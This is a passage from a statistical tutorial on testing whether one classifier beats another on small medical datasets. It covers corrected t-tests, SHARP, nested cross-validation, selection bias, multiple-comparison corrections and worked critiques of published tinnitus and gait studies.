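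| 100 | 6 points | 0.24 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 100 | 0 points | 1.00 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 2,600 | 0 points | 1.00 | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 16,000 | 1 point | 0.015 | 1% | 99% | Below 0.1% |

With 100 patients, there is a 70% probability that one procedure is better by more than 2 points, even if the two tie exactly. A tie becomes convincing only with about 2,600 patients. In the last row, the difference is statistically significant but almost certainly too small to matter. Someone looking only at P values would have drawn the wrong conclusion from both the second and fourth rows.

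A study of 100 patients can therefore almost never establish practical equality within 2 points, unless the two procedures disagree much less often than A and B do. A wider region makes equality easier to show, so researchers who choose the region after seeing the results can get the answer they want. The probabilities also depend on the assumed ρ, as the corrected P value does, and on the flat prior, which treats a 50-point lead as being as plausible as a 1-point lead. Corani and Benavoli's formulas also work with priors that favour small differences, which would pull the hospital's estimate towards zero.

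### Estimating the correlation by splitting the data in half

Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem rules out an unbiased variance estimate from ordinary cross-validation, but Zeng and colleagues change the procedure in a test they call SHARP (split-half repeated). They randomly divide the patients into two halves and run K-fold cross-validation separately inside each half. They average the fold differences within each half, so each division gives two results. They then divide the patients again, up to 60 times in their experiments.

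Two results from the same division are independent, because the halves have no patients in common. Results from different divisions share patients, so they have some correlation ρ. This difference is enough to estimate both unknowns. If σ² is the variance of one result, the squared difference between two halves of the same division is on average 2σ². For two results from different divisions, it is on average 2σ²(1 − ρ). Comparing the two averages gives ρ, and with J divisions the variance of the overall mean is

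σ² [1/(2J) + ((J − 1)/J) ρ].

Zeng and colleagues fit σ² and ρ by a likelihood method, assuming normally distributed results and no true difference, and compare the mean with the resulting standard error. They chose this version over several others because it controlled type I errors best in preliminary simulations.

They then compared SHARP with 12 other tests on the 420 simulated scenarios that had revealed the errors of the ordinary t-test. SHARP's type I error rate was clearly above 5% in almost none of them, and the 5×2 t-test did equally well. The corrected t-test's rate was clearly above 5% in 19% of the scenarios with 5-fold cross-validation and in 44% with 10-fold. "Clearly" is a lenient standard here because each scenario had at most 100 samples. Even with 100, a test had to find a false difference in at least 10 before the lower end of the confidence interval passed 5%, so a true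 rate of 7% would usually not have counted as clearly above 5%.

The corrected test probably failed partly because the labels were shuffled separately in the two copies of each sample, which raises the correlation between folds above the value that comes from shared test patients. The test assumes that this correlation, ρ, is 0.2 with five folds but only 0.1 with ten, which may be why it did worse with ten. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the study with another simulation scheme, the corrected test controlled type I errors. It is hard to say which scheme better resembles comparing two real procedures trained on the same labels.

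To measure power, they shuffled labels in only one copy, so that the model trained on the clean copy was truly better. SHARP with five folds detected this difference more often than any other test that controlled type I errors. Averaged over all scenarios, its power was 27.8 percentage points higher than the 5×2 t-test's. The corrected t-test came second and matched SHARP under the other simulation scheme. These averages include scenarios in which the researchers shuffled every label in one copy, so they don't predict the power to detect a 6-point difference with 100 patients.

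SHARP's 95% intervals contained the true difference 96% of the time on average. The corrected test with five folds averaged 95%, but its coverage varied widely between scenarios because the assumed correlation was too high in some and too low in others. The 5×2 t-test's intervals were so wide that they contained the true difference almost every time.

A few brain-imaging researchers have used the empirical test of differences. Its P value is twice the share of folds won by the procedure that wins less often. In the running example, B would win about a third of the folds, so P would be about 0.7 no matter how many times the hospital repeated the run. The test compares the mean difference with the spread of single folds, which is too cautious unless ρ is above 0.5. It had the lowest power of the main tests that allow for overlap.

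To estimate ρ, SHARP trains on less than half the data. With 100 patients, each half has 50, and 5-fold cross-validation within a half trains on 40. SHARP therefore compares procedures trained on 40 patients, but the hospital would train the winner on all 100. The better procedure can change between those sample sizes, as it did in Eve and colleagues' tissue images. Adjusting the standard error can't fix this, because the error is in the estimated difference.

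Rare classes make the problem worse. If 20 of the 100 patients are sick, each half has 10 sick patients and each of its five test folds has only 2. Zeng and colleagues excluded samples of 100 from their digit-recognition experiments because they could not guarantee an example of every digit in each test set after halving the data.

For these reasons, they recommend SHARP as the default for a single dataset but consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative, especially for small samples. With the corrected test, models train on 90 of the 100 patients, and no extra training runs are needed because the test uses ordinary cross-validation results. They don't say at what sample size to switch, but a researcher could plot each procedure's accuracy against the number of training patients and avoid SHARP if the two curves are still converging or crossing. Both simulation schemes come from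 the team that designed SHARP, and the work is a preprint, so SHARP's advantage over the corrected test still needs an independent check.

### When two procedures are nearly the same

For stable procedures, researchers can also use the large-sample theory mentioned earlier. It treats the cross-validated average as approximately normal around the average true error of the K trained models and estimates the standard error from the spread within the folds. Many standard procedures are stable, so researchers might expect the theory to apply to the difference between two of them as well.

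Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) prove in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that this can be wrong. They study the Lasso and a closely related method, soft-thresholding. The Lasso is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets some to zero. Soft-thresholding fits an ordinary regression, then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. The paper compares two versions of each method with slightly different penalties.

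The stability condition requires the ratio nγ/σ² to shrink to zero as the number of training cases, n, grows. Here γ measures how much the results on new cases change when the researcher replaces one training case, leaving out any change in their average, and σ² is the variance of the results from one new case to another.

For a single Lasso model, σ² stays roughly constant because the outcomes are noisy, while γ shrinks quickly, so the ratio goes to zero and the intervals are valid in large samples. In a comparison, the same noise affects both models and largely cancels. As the sample grows, the two versions approach the same prediction rule and σ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n². But γ shrinks no faster than 1/(n²√n), so the ratio grows at least as fast as √n.

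A rough calculation shows why γ shrinks so slowly. If a feature has no real effect on the outcome, its estimated coefficient typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which can be close to the cut-off below which soft-thresholding sets it to zero. Replacing one training case moves the coefficient by about 1/n, so it has about a 1/√n chance of crossing the cut-off. When it crosses, the difference between the two versions changes by about 1/n. Multiplying the square of this change by the chance of crossing gives about 1/(n²√n).

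Taking the difference between two models cancels the noise they share, and most of what remains is instability in training, which the standard error does not cover. In a simulation by Bayle and colleagues, the confidence intervals for a single Lasso model had accurate coverage, but those for the difference between two Lasso models contained the true value far too rarely. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because the instability keeps growing relative to the standard error.

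The proofs cover linear regression with squared error and independent, normally distributed features. Such ideal data should make valid intervals easier to obtain, so the failure is a serious warning. But the theorems concern only the large-sample intervals, not the corrected t-test or SHARP, and they don't cover classifiers. The danger is greatest when two procedures converge on the same predictions, as two settings of one penalised regression do. A and B disagree on 22% of patients, so the hospital's comparison probably isn't of this type. A researcher who compares two penalty values for the same classifier has more reason to be careful.

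### Comparing procedures on several datasets

All these tests support claims only about the population that one dataset came from. That is enough if the hospital just wants a classifier for its own patients. A researcher who claims that procedure A is better in general needs results from several datasets. The overlap between folds then matters less, because separate datasets have no patients in common.

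Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two procedures, A and B, across several datasets. The researcher cross-validates both on every dataset and keeps only the mean difference in accuracy from each. The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the datasets where A is ahead. If neither procedure is better, each difference is equally likely to favour A or B. Because the test uses ranks, one dataset with an enormous difference cannot determine the result. For more than two procedures, Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks all of them on each dataset and compares their average ranks.

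The Wilcoxon test gives too many type I errors when researchers apply it to folds, but it is valid here because the datasets, unlike folds, are independent.

With few datasets, the test cannot reach significance. Five datasets allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and the two most extreme are A winning every time and B winning every time. The smallest possible two-sided P value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625. With six datasets, it is 2/64, or 0.031, but a single reversal makes the result non-significant. If A leads by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points on five datasets and B leads by 1 point on the sixth, P is again 0.0625.

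For two to five datasets, Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest instead applying SHARP or the corrected t-test to each dataset and checking whether the results are in the same direction, which they describe as informal evidence. They recommend the Wilcoxon test for six or more datasets but warn that its power is low with fewer than ten. In many areas of medicine, researchers struggle to find even two or three comparable datasets.

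The Wilcoxon test also ignores how precise each difference is. A 6-point lead counts the same whether it comes from 100 patients or 10,000. Corani and Benavoli account for precision by calculating, for each dataset, the probability that A is better. They then treat the datasets as independent and use these probabilities to calculate the distribution of the number of datasets on which A is better. In their simulations, this method was less powerful than the Wilcoxon test after one run of cross-validation per dataset, but generally more powerful after ten. Both methods kept the type I error rate at the intended level.

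If five hospitals each get the result from the running example, an 88% probability that A is better, then the probability that A is better in at least three of them is about 98%. The Wilcoxon test on the same five results can't give a P value below 0.0625. But the 98% describes these five hospitals and doesn't measure how much hospitals differ, so it gives less support to a claim about a sixth hospital.

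### Choosing a test

The choice depends mainly on what the researcher wants to claim and how many patients there are.

| Situation | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained classifiers and a set of new patients | McNemar's test | Does not show what would happen after retraining |
| Two procedures and about 100 patients | Corrected t-test on ten runs of 10-fold cross-validation | Assumes the correlation between folds |
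| Two procedures and enough patients that half of them would train both well | SHARP | Compares procedures trained on less than half the data |
| Too little computing time for more than ten training runs per procedure | 5×2 F-test | Low power, and trains on half the data |
| A claim that two procedures are practically equal | Bayesian correlated t-test with a region chosen in advance | Usually needs thousands of patients for a narrow region |
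| Two settings of one procedure with nearly identical predictions | McNemar's test on new patients, if the claim concerns the trained classifiers | Large-sample cross-validation intervals may be far too narrow |
| Two procedures on two to five datasets | Corrected t-test or SHARP on each, then a check that the results agree | Gives only informal evidence about other datasets |
| Two procedures on six or more datasets | Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the mean differences | Low power with fewer than ten datasets |
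| More than two procedures on many datasets | Friedman test, then comparisons of pairs | Ignores how precise each dataset's result is |

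## Tuning and picking the best of several classifiers

The tests in the previous section assume that the hospital chose A and B before seeing any results. But researchers usually try several versions of a classifier, with different settings or different features (the measurements it uses), and report the version that scored best. On average that score is too high, because the best score is usually due partly to luck.

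### The best of ten equal classifiers

Suppose the hospital has ten trained classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 78%, and tests them all on the same 100 patients. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.78 × 0.22/100), or 4.1 percentage points, so some of the ten will score well above 78% by chance.

Each classifier's luck has two parts. All ten share the first part, for example when the test set contains many easy patients. The other part is the classifier's own. If the correlation between any two classifiers' errors is r, the shared part has variance rσ² and the classifier's own part has variance (1 − r)σ². Shared luck doesn't affect which classifier wins, and it averages out to zero over many test sets. The winner is the classifier with the most luck of its own, so its score exceeds its true accuracy by an average of

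e_M √(1 − r) √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of patients, and e_M is the average of the largest of M independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of e_M is 0.56 for two classifiers, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

If the errors are independent, the excess for ten classifiers is 6.4 points. A correlation of 0.42, like that between the errors of A and B in the running example, would reduce the excess to 4.9 points. The winner would then score about 83% on average, although none of the ten is better than 78%.

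| Patients | Best of 10, independent errors | Best of 2, r = 0.42 | Best of 10, r = 0.42 | Best of 50, r = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 points | 2.5 points | 6.9 points | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 1.8 points | 4.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 200 | 4.5 points | 1.3 points | 3.4 points | 5.0 points |
| 500 | 2.9 points | 0.8 points | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |

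Halving the excess takes four times as many patients.

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the excess smaller because a better candidate needs less luck to win. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the excess for eight ways of prompting and running one language model on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions. They repeatedly drew 64 questions, scored all eight versions on them and picked the best, whose score was 3.1 points too high on average. For eight classifiers of breast cancer data, all more than 95% accurate, the excess was 1.0 point. The normal approximation overstates the excess for such accurate classifiers when there are few test cases, since a classifier that is right 97% of the time can gain at most 3 points from luck.

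The language-model version with the highest score was on average only 0.4 points less accurate than the best version available. Choosing by score was therefore reasonable, even though the top score was a poor estimate of that version's accuracy.

All the candidates should be tested on the same cases. When Viakhirev and colleagues split the 64 questions into separate sets of eight, one for each version, the excess rose from 3.1 to 18.9 points. If the hospital tested each of its ten classifiers on a separate group of ten patients, the highest score would average about 96%.

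### Nested cross-validation

The hospital can avoid the excess by scoring the winner on patients who were not used to choose it. With plenty of data, it would set some patients aside for this. With only 100 patients, it can use nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop assesses the result. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first distinguishing between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one.

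If procedure A has ten candidate settings, the steps are:

1. Set aside 10 patients as the outer test fold.
2. Divide the other 90 into five inner folds of 18.
3. For each setting, train on 72 patients and score on the other 18. Do this for all five inner folds and average the scores.
4. Choose the setting with the best average. Decide beforehand how to break ties, for example by preferring the simpler setting.
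5. Retrain with that setting on all 90 patients.
6. Test the resulting classifier once on the 10 patients set aside.
7. Repeat all this for each of the other nine outer folds.

This takes 10 × (5 × 10 + 1) = 510 training runs, compared with 10 for a procedure whose settings are fixed. The ten outer results estimate the accuracy of the whole procedure, including tuning. Different outer folds may have different settings. To get a classifier to install, the hospital runs steps 2 to 5 once more on all 100 patients. It still uses the outer results to estimate how well that classifier will do.

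Every step that learns from the data has to happen inside the loops, and Baygin and colleagues set out where each one belongs. Researchers use the training patients to calculate the values for rescaling measurements or filling in missing ones, then apply those values unchanged to the test patients. They rank and select features separately in each training set. They choose the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a patient as sick, before looking at the outer fold.

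Early stopping ends training when the score on a monitoring set stops improving. The monitoring patients therefore influence the classifier and must come from the outer training set. If patients have several rows each, both loops must keep each patient's rows together. If only the outer loop does so, its scores are not inflated, but the inner loop may favour settings that help the classifier recognise individual patients.

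To compare A with B, the hospital tunes each of them separately inside the same outer folds, then applies the corrected t-test to the differences between their outer scores. (Bates and colleagues use "nested cross-validation" for something else, a way of estimating the error of a cross-validation estimate.)

### Experiments on data with no signal

Varma and Simon (2006) gave the classic demonstration of the bias in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. They simulated 40 patients in two equal classes, each with 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to the class, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They used shrunken centroids, a classifier that assigns a patient to the class with the most similar average gene profile. They tuned it by choosing the setting with the lowest 10-fold cross-validation error, then took that error as the estimate of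 the classifier's error.

Over at least 1,000 such datasets, the estimated error averaged 37.8%, and in 18.5% of them it was below 30%. A researcher with one of the datasets in that 18.5% would have reported an accuracy above 70% for a classifier that did no better than chance. With a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, the estimated error averaged 41.7%.

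Nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2% for shrunken centroids, slightly above the true error of 50%. A likely cause is the leave-one-out outer loop, because removing one patient from a balanced dataset leaves the other class with one more patient. Varma and Simon attribute the difference to training on 39 patients instead of 40, but that can't be the reason, because with no signal the true error is 50% for any training set.

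Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, extended the experiment to samples of 20 to 1,000 cases. Each case had 50 features of pure noise. They selected features and tuned settings for a support vector machine and a logistic regression, and repeated each analysis 50 times at each sample size.

| Scheme | Steps that used all the data, including test cases | Estimated accuracy (true value 50%) |
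|---|---|---|
| Single training/test split | None | Close to 50% at nearly every sample size |
| Nested cross-validation | None | Close to 50% at nearly every sample size |
| Partly nested | Tuning | Support vector machine significantly above 50% at 56% of sample sizes, logistic regression at 2% |
| Partly nested | Feature selection | Significantly above 50% at every sample size |
| "K-fold cross-validation" | Feature selection and tuning | Furthest above 50% in small samples, and still above it with 1,000 cases |

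The last scheme's name is misleading, because Vabalas and colleagues used it for selecting features and settings on the whole dataset and then cross-validating only the final training step. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation of a procedure with fixed settings and features doesn't have this bias.

They also surveyed 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants, and smaller studies reported higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Faulty validation would produce this pattern, but so would the tendency to publish only impressive results, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

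### Recent measurements of the same bias

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effects of several mistakes on 2,047 real datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Roth ran each analysis once correctly and once with a single mistake, then compared the AUROCs.

| Mistake | Average increase in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Choosing among configurations by test score | 0.040 |
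| Choosing among algorithms by test score | 0.013 |
| Using test data for early stopping | 0.008 |
| Rescaling or similar preprocessing on all the data | At most 0.005 |

Roth estimates that about 90% of the increase from selection at these sample sizes is noise. At 5,000 rows, the increase from picking a seed had disappeared. The datasets were tables, and most experiments used logistic regression or random forests (averages of many decision trees), so the figures may differ for images and text.

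Selecting features on all the data did little harm in a typical dataset, which seems to conflict with the result of Vabalas and colleagues, but the median dataset had only 18 features. The average increase was 0.018 in datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. The simulated samples had 50 features, so those with fewer than 500 cases also exceeded that ratio, as do many studies of genes or brain scans.

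The bias also depends on how hard the task is. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) reports a bias of only about 0.01 on a dataset where nearly every method classified almost all patients correctly. Preprocessing all rows before cross-validation changed the average accuracy by less than 0.006 but changed which method ranked first. Picking the method with the best hold-out accuracy would have produced a perfect score.

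*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reviewed published kidney-disease studies and found higher accuracies in those where test data had leaked into training. Only five studies had little leakage, and the studies also differed in other ways, so the size of the difference in accuracy is uncertain.

Selection bias can be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals from their structure. Researchers can check this on their own data by comparing the selected model's ordinary cross-validation score with its nested cross-validation score.

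### Unequal tuning

Researchers who propose a new method often tune it carefully but run the older method, the baseline, with default settings. This favours the new method in two ways, the first of which is selection bias. If the baseline and 20 settings of the new method all have a true accuracy of 78%, the highest-scoring setting will beat the baseline by about 6 points on average in a test on 100 patients (again with r = 0.42). Nested cross-validation removes this false lead.

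It doesn't remove the second advantage, which is that tuning often makes a classifier better. A tuned new method may beat an untuned baseline on future patients too, but the baseline might have improved just as much with the same tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues cite reanalyses in recommender systems and two other fields where fairer comparisons changed the conclusions. A fair comparison gives both methods the same inner folds and a similar budget of configurations or computing time. Equal budgets can still favour the method with fewer settings to tune, so it helps to show how each method's score changes as the budget grows.

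The search for settings also adds variance. Bouthillier and colleagues ran each of three common search methods 20 times per task, with up to 200 trials in each run and everything else held fixed. On average, the search caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights, and less than resampling the data. Because the sources interact, their separate variances can't be added to get the total.

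Repeating the search for every split captures all this variation but takes far more computing time. In their experiments, 100 results took 1,070 hours that way and 21 hours when they tuned once and reused the settings. Results that share settings all depend on the outcome of one search, so they are correlated, and averaging more of them eventually stops improving precision. When only the initial weights changed between runs, the average of 100 runs was at best as precise as the average of two separately tuned runs. When everything except the tuning changed, it was as precise as the average of 2 to 100 separately tuned runs, depending on the task.

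### Requiring one method to win most of the time

Bouthillier and colleagues base their criterion on the probability that A beats B in a single run. To apply it, the researcher trains both methods on the same series of splits, calculates the share of splits that A wins, and bootstraps a confidence interval for that share. A counts as better if the whole interval lies above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The second condition excludes differences that are real but too small to matter.

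They simulated comparisons with 50 splits, using variances from their five tasks.

| Rule for declaring A better | Type I error rate | Share of meaningful differences missed |
|---|---|---|
| A scores higher by a set margin in one run | About 10% | About 75% |
| A's average over 50 runs is higher by the same margin | Below 5% | About 90% |
| The probability criterion | About 5% | About 30% |

The margin was the size of a typical published improvement, which explains why the second rule missed so much.

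The criterion has two weaknesses in small studies. First, the probability depends on the size of the test set as well as on the methods. In the running example, A has a 6-point advantage but wins only about 52% of ten-patient folds, because another 26% are ties. It would win about 88% of 100-patient test sets if retraining added no noise. Second, the bootstrap, like the ordinary t-test, wrongly treats repeated splits of the same 100 patients as independent, so its interval is too narrow.

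Public rankings often rest on weaker evidence. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined up to 20 top models on each of ten public leaderboards and compared them in pairs. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average had a tiny lead compared with the variation between tasks, won on no more than 60% of the tasks, or fell behind when a fifth or less of the tasks were removed. On the benchmark Oh studied most closely, these problems were most common among the top ten models.

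### Correcting for many comparisons

Trying many versions also raises the type I error rate. Suppose the hospital compares ten new classifiers with its existing one, and all eleven are equally good. If it runs McNemar's test only on the best of the ten, it will wrongly conclude that the new classifier is better about 14% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the probability of at least one type I error at or below 5%. The table shows how much harder the correction makes it to detect the difference in the running example, where the classifiers disagree on 22% of patients and the true difference is 6 points.

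| Comparisons | P value needed | Smallest significant gap with 100 patients | Power with 100 patients | Patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 9.2 points | 25% | 480 |
| 10 (each new classifier against the old one) | 0.005 | 13.2 points | 6% | 810 |
| 45 (every pair among ten classifiers) | 0.0011 | 15.3 points | 2% | 1,030 |

Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. For ten comparisons, the researcher sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first P value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roth used for 29 experiments, allows more false positives in exchange for more power. It limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant, which suits a first screening better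 than a final choice.

None of these methods corrects the estimated difference, so it still overstates the winner's lead on average. Bouthillier and colleagues add that in competitions with hundreds of entrants, the correction becomes very strict and the choice of winner is partly arbitrary. Making fewer comparisons is often more efficient. The hospital could name one comparison in advance, or it could pick the best of the ten on its current patients and test only that one against the old classifier on new patients, a single test that needs no correction.

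### When there are too few patients for two loops

Nested cross-validation works in principle with 30 patients, but the inner loop has only 27 to choose settings with. A setting's inner score has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the choice between settings that differ by 2 or 3 points is close to random. If only six of the 30 patients are sick, some inner folds will contain just one sick patient.

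One solution is to fix every choice before looking at the data, including the features, settings, decision threshold and performance measure. The researcher can take them from earlier studies, software defaults or a different dataset. Baygin and colleagues agree that nesting adds little in this case, because there is no selection to correct for. The fixed settings may not be the best, but with 30 patients tuning may not find better ones. Another option is to average the predictions of all the candidates instead of choosing one.

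If the researcher has already tried several versions, the result is exploratory, and the report should state how many there were and give all their scores, including those of abandoned attempts. It can also roughly correct the best score using the formula for the best of M classifiers. Viakhirev and colleagues mention another method, published by Tibshirani and Tibshirani in 2009, that estimates the bias from the cross-validation results. If the hospital's classifier A had been the best of ten similar versions on the same 100 patients, its score of 78% would suggest a true accuracy of about 73%, which the hospital could check on new patients.

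## Judging a published comparison on a small patient set

Published comparisons usually include a table of accuracies but not the individual predictions. The number of patients and the reported percentages still limit what those predictions could be, so a few calculations can often show whether the claimed winner is really ahead.

### Seven checks

1. Count the independent patients, then those in the rarer class. With 20 sick patients, each one changes the sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the classifier identifies) by 5 points, however many healthy people took part.
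2. Find out whether the result concerns finished classifiers, tested on separate patients, or learning procedures, averaged over folds. Readers will meet the first design more often: Eve and colleagues cite an analysis covering 10,963 healthcare studies, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used cross-validation.
3. Convert the percentages into counts. Multiply the sensitivity by the number of sick patients, and the specificity (the share of healthy people correctly labelled as healthy) by the number of healthy people. If the results are far from whole numbers, the percentages may be averages over folds or may refer to images instead of patients.
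4. Calculate an interval for the difference. The formula given earlier needs the number of discordant cases, which papers seldom report, but the counts set limits on it. Within each class, two classifiers disagree on at least as many people as the gap between their correct counts. If both are right more than half the time, they disagree on at most the sum of their errors.
5. Check the significance test. McNemar's test suits finished classifiers, and cross-validated results need a test that allows for overlapping folds. *Feature level quantitative ultrasound and CT information fusion*, a study of 71 cancer patients, used McNemar's test to compare a new method with five others, which also calls for a correction for five comparisons.
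6. Check the tuning and the baseline. See whether the researchers made every choice inside the training data and tuned the competing methods equally. Also work out the accuracy of always predicting the commoner class.
7. Restate the claim at the strength the data allow. Oh points out that this requires no new experiments, and that a higher mean score establishes only that a model ranks first on average.

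Converting scores into counts of errors is sometimes enough to judge a comparison. Orfanos, Sanghan and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Machine Learning Framework for Post-Stroke Gait Abnormality Classification*, compared seven classifiers that use motion sensors on the shins to tell 16 stroke patients from 16 healthy people. They ranked the classifiers by F1 score, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of patients identified, FP the number of healthy people labelled as patients, and FN the number of patients missed. A random forest came first with 0.94, ahead of two others with 0.91 and 0.90. With 16 patients, a score of 0.94 means two errors and scores of 0.91 and 0.90 both mean three, so the random forest classified only one more person correctly than each of the other two.

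### Three procedures for recognising tinnitus

In *Whole-brain functional activity and connectivity for the classification of subjective tinnitus*, Song, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 63 people with subjective tinnitus (a sound only the patient hears) and 84 people without it. They calculated 7,134 measurements from each person's scan and used them to compare logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest by leave-one-out cross-validation. They concluded that the support vector machine performed best.

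Each person counts once, so there are 147 independent units, 63 of them in the rarer class. Each procedure produced 147 classifiers, each trained on 146 people, so the claim is about the learning procedures rather than any single classifier. For the support vector machine, the reported sensitivity of 73.02% means that 0.7302 × 63 ≈ 46 patients were correctly classified, and the specificity of 85.71% means that 0.8571 × 84 ≈ 72 controls were. The other percentages also convert to whole numbers of people.

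| Procedure | Patients correct (of 63) | Controls correct (of 84) | Total correct (of 147) | Accuracy and Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 46 | 72 | 118 | 80% (73% to 86%) |
| Logistic regression | 49 | 62 | 111 | 76% (68% to 82%) |
| Random forest | 42 | 66 | 108 | 73% (66% to 80%) |

The support vector machine misclassified 17 patients and 12 controls, while logistic regression misclassified 14 patients and 22 controls. The support vector machine therefore classified seven more people correctly, a lead of 4.8 percentage points. The two classifiers disagreed on at least 13 people, because their error counts differed by 3 among the patients and 10 among the controls. If they never misclassified the same person, they disagreed on 65.

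The true number is probably somewhere in between. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) ran five classifiers on 12 medical imaging tasks and found that two classifiers were typically both right on 67% of cases. At that rate, both classifiers here would be right on about 99 people, only the support vector machine on 19, and only logistic regression on 12.

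With those 31 discordant cases, the standard error is √(31/147 − 0.0476²)/√147, or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval is 4.8 ± 7.4 points. The last column of the table uses Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which replaces 1/147 with 1/147 + 1/146. That column is only a rough guide for leave-one-out.

| Discordant cases | Only support vector machine right | Only logistic regression right | Exact McNemar P | 95% interval for the lead | Corrected 95% interval |
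|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (minimum) | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.0 to 9.5 points | −2.0 to 11.6 points |
| 31 (plausible) | 19 | 12 | 0.28 | −2.6 to 12.1 points | −5.8 to 15.3 points |
| 65 (maximum) | 36 | 29 | 0.46 | −6.0 to 15.5 points | −10.6 to 20.1 points |

The exact test gives no significant result for any possible table. It also treats the cross-validated predictions as independent. Zeng and colleagues found that this makes type I errors more common, so these P values are probably too low.

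The comparison with the random forest is less clear. The support vector machine classified ten more people correctly, and the two classifiers disagreed on between 10 and 68 people. McNemar's test would give P < 0.05 if they disagreed on 20 people or fewer, for example with a split of 15 to 5. With a Bonferroni correction for the three possible pairs, the limit would be 14 people. If both were right on 99 people, they disagreed on 28 and P is about 0.09. A published table of paired results would have shown the actual number of disagreements.

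Song and colleagues did not report a significance test for the comparison, but they avoided several common mistakes. They selected features separately in each training set, and they fixed and published the settings of all three procedures. They were also cautious in their discussion, where they called the three "broadly comparable" and asked for validation at other hospitals instead of naming a winner.

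Each of the 147 training sets could yield a different set of features, but the results list a single set of 21, and the methods section does not explain how the researchers chose it. They ran the support vector machine with its software's default settings but gave logistic regression a penalty ten times stronger than the default, without giving a reason. A different penalty might have changed the ranking of the classifiers.

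The decision threshold may also explain part of the lead. Logistic regression labelled 71 people as patients and the support vector machine labelled 58, while the true number was 63. Their AUROCs, which do not depend on a threshold, were closer, at 0.80 and 0.82.

The evidence that the scans separate the two groups is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking. Always answering "no tinnitus" would be right for 84 of the 147 people, or 57%, and all three Wilson intervals lie well above that. But tinnitus may not be the only difference between the groups. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the controls had only simple hearing checks, so undetected hearing loss could have affected the scans. The patients' ages also varied more than the controls', with a standard deviation of 15.8 years against 9.5, and a classifier might pick up effects of age.

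One could fairly claim from these data that all three procedures distinguished the groups better than a constant guess at this hospital, and that the support vector machine scored highest but may not be the best procedure. If the true difference between two trained classifiers were 4.8 points and they classified 21% of people differently, detecting that difference with 80% power would require about 730 new people.

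*Development and internal validation of a prediction model for hypoxic hepatitis* describes a similar result more carefully. In 626 heart-surgery patients, cross-validation gave AUROCs of 0.933 and 0.911 for two machine-learning methods and 0.904 for logistic regression. The paper presents these results as exploratory and says they are "not interpreted as evidence of superiority over the logistic model".

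### How often claims of outperformance may be false

Christodoulou and colleagues applied a similar calculation to papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective medical imaging conference. Of the 347 papers they examined, 126 were on classification and 221 on segmentation, which means outlining a structure such as a tumour in an image. More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test to support their conclusions. The median lead was 0.01 in both groups, in accuracy for classification and in Dice score for segmentation. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1.

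For each paper with enough information, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. Their Bayesian calculation for classification starts from a flat prior and updates it with the numbers of cases that only the first method or only the second got right. Papers rarely report these counts, so the team reconstructed them from the two accuracies and a typical figure of 67% for the cases that both methods get right.

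In version 1 of the running example, the numbers are 14 and 8, so the probability that B is at least as accurate as A equals the probability of 15 or more heads in 23 tosses of a fair coin, which is 10.5%. For segmentation, they used a t distribution for the difference between the mean Dice scores. They assumed a correlation of 0.67 between the two methods' scores and estimated the standard deviations where papers gave none.

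| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
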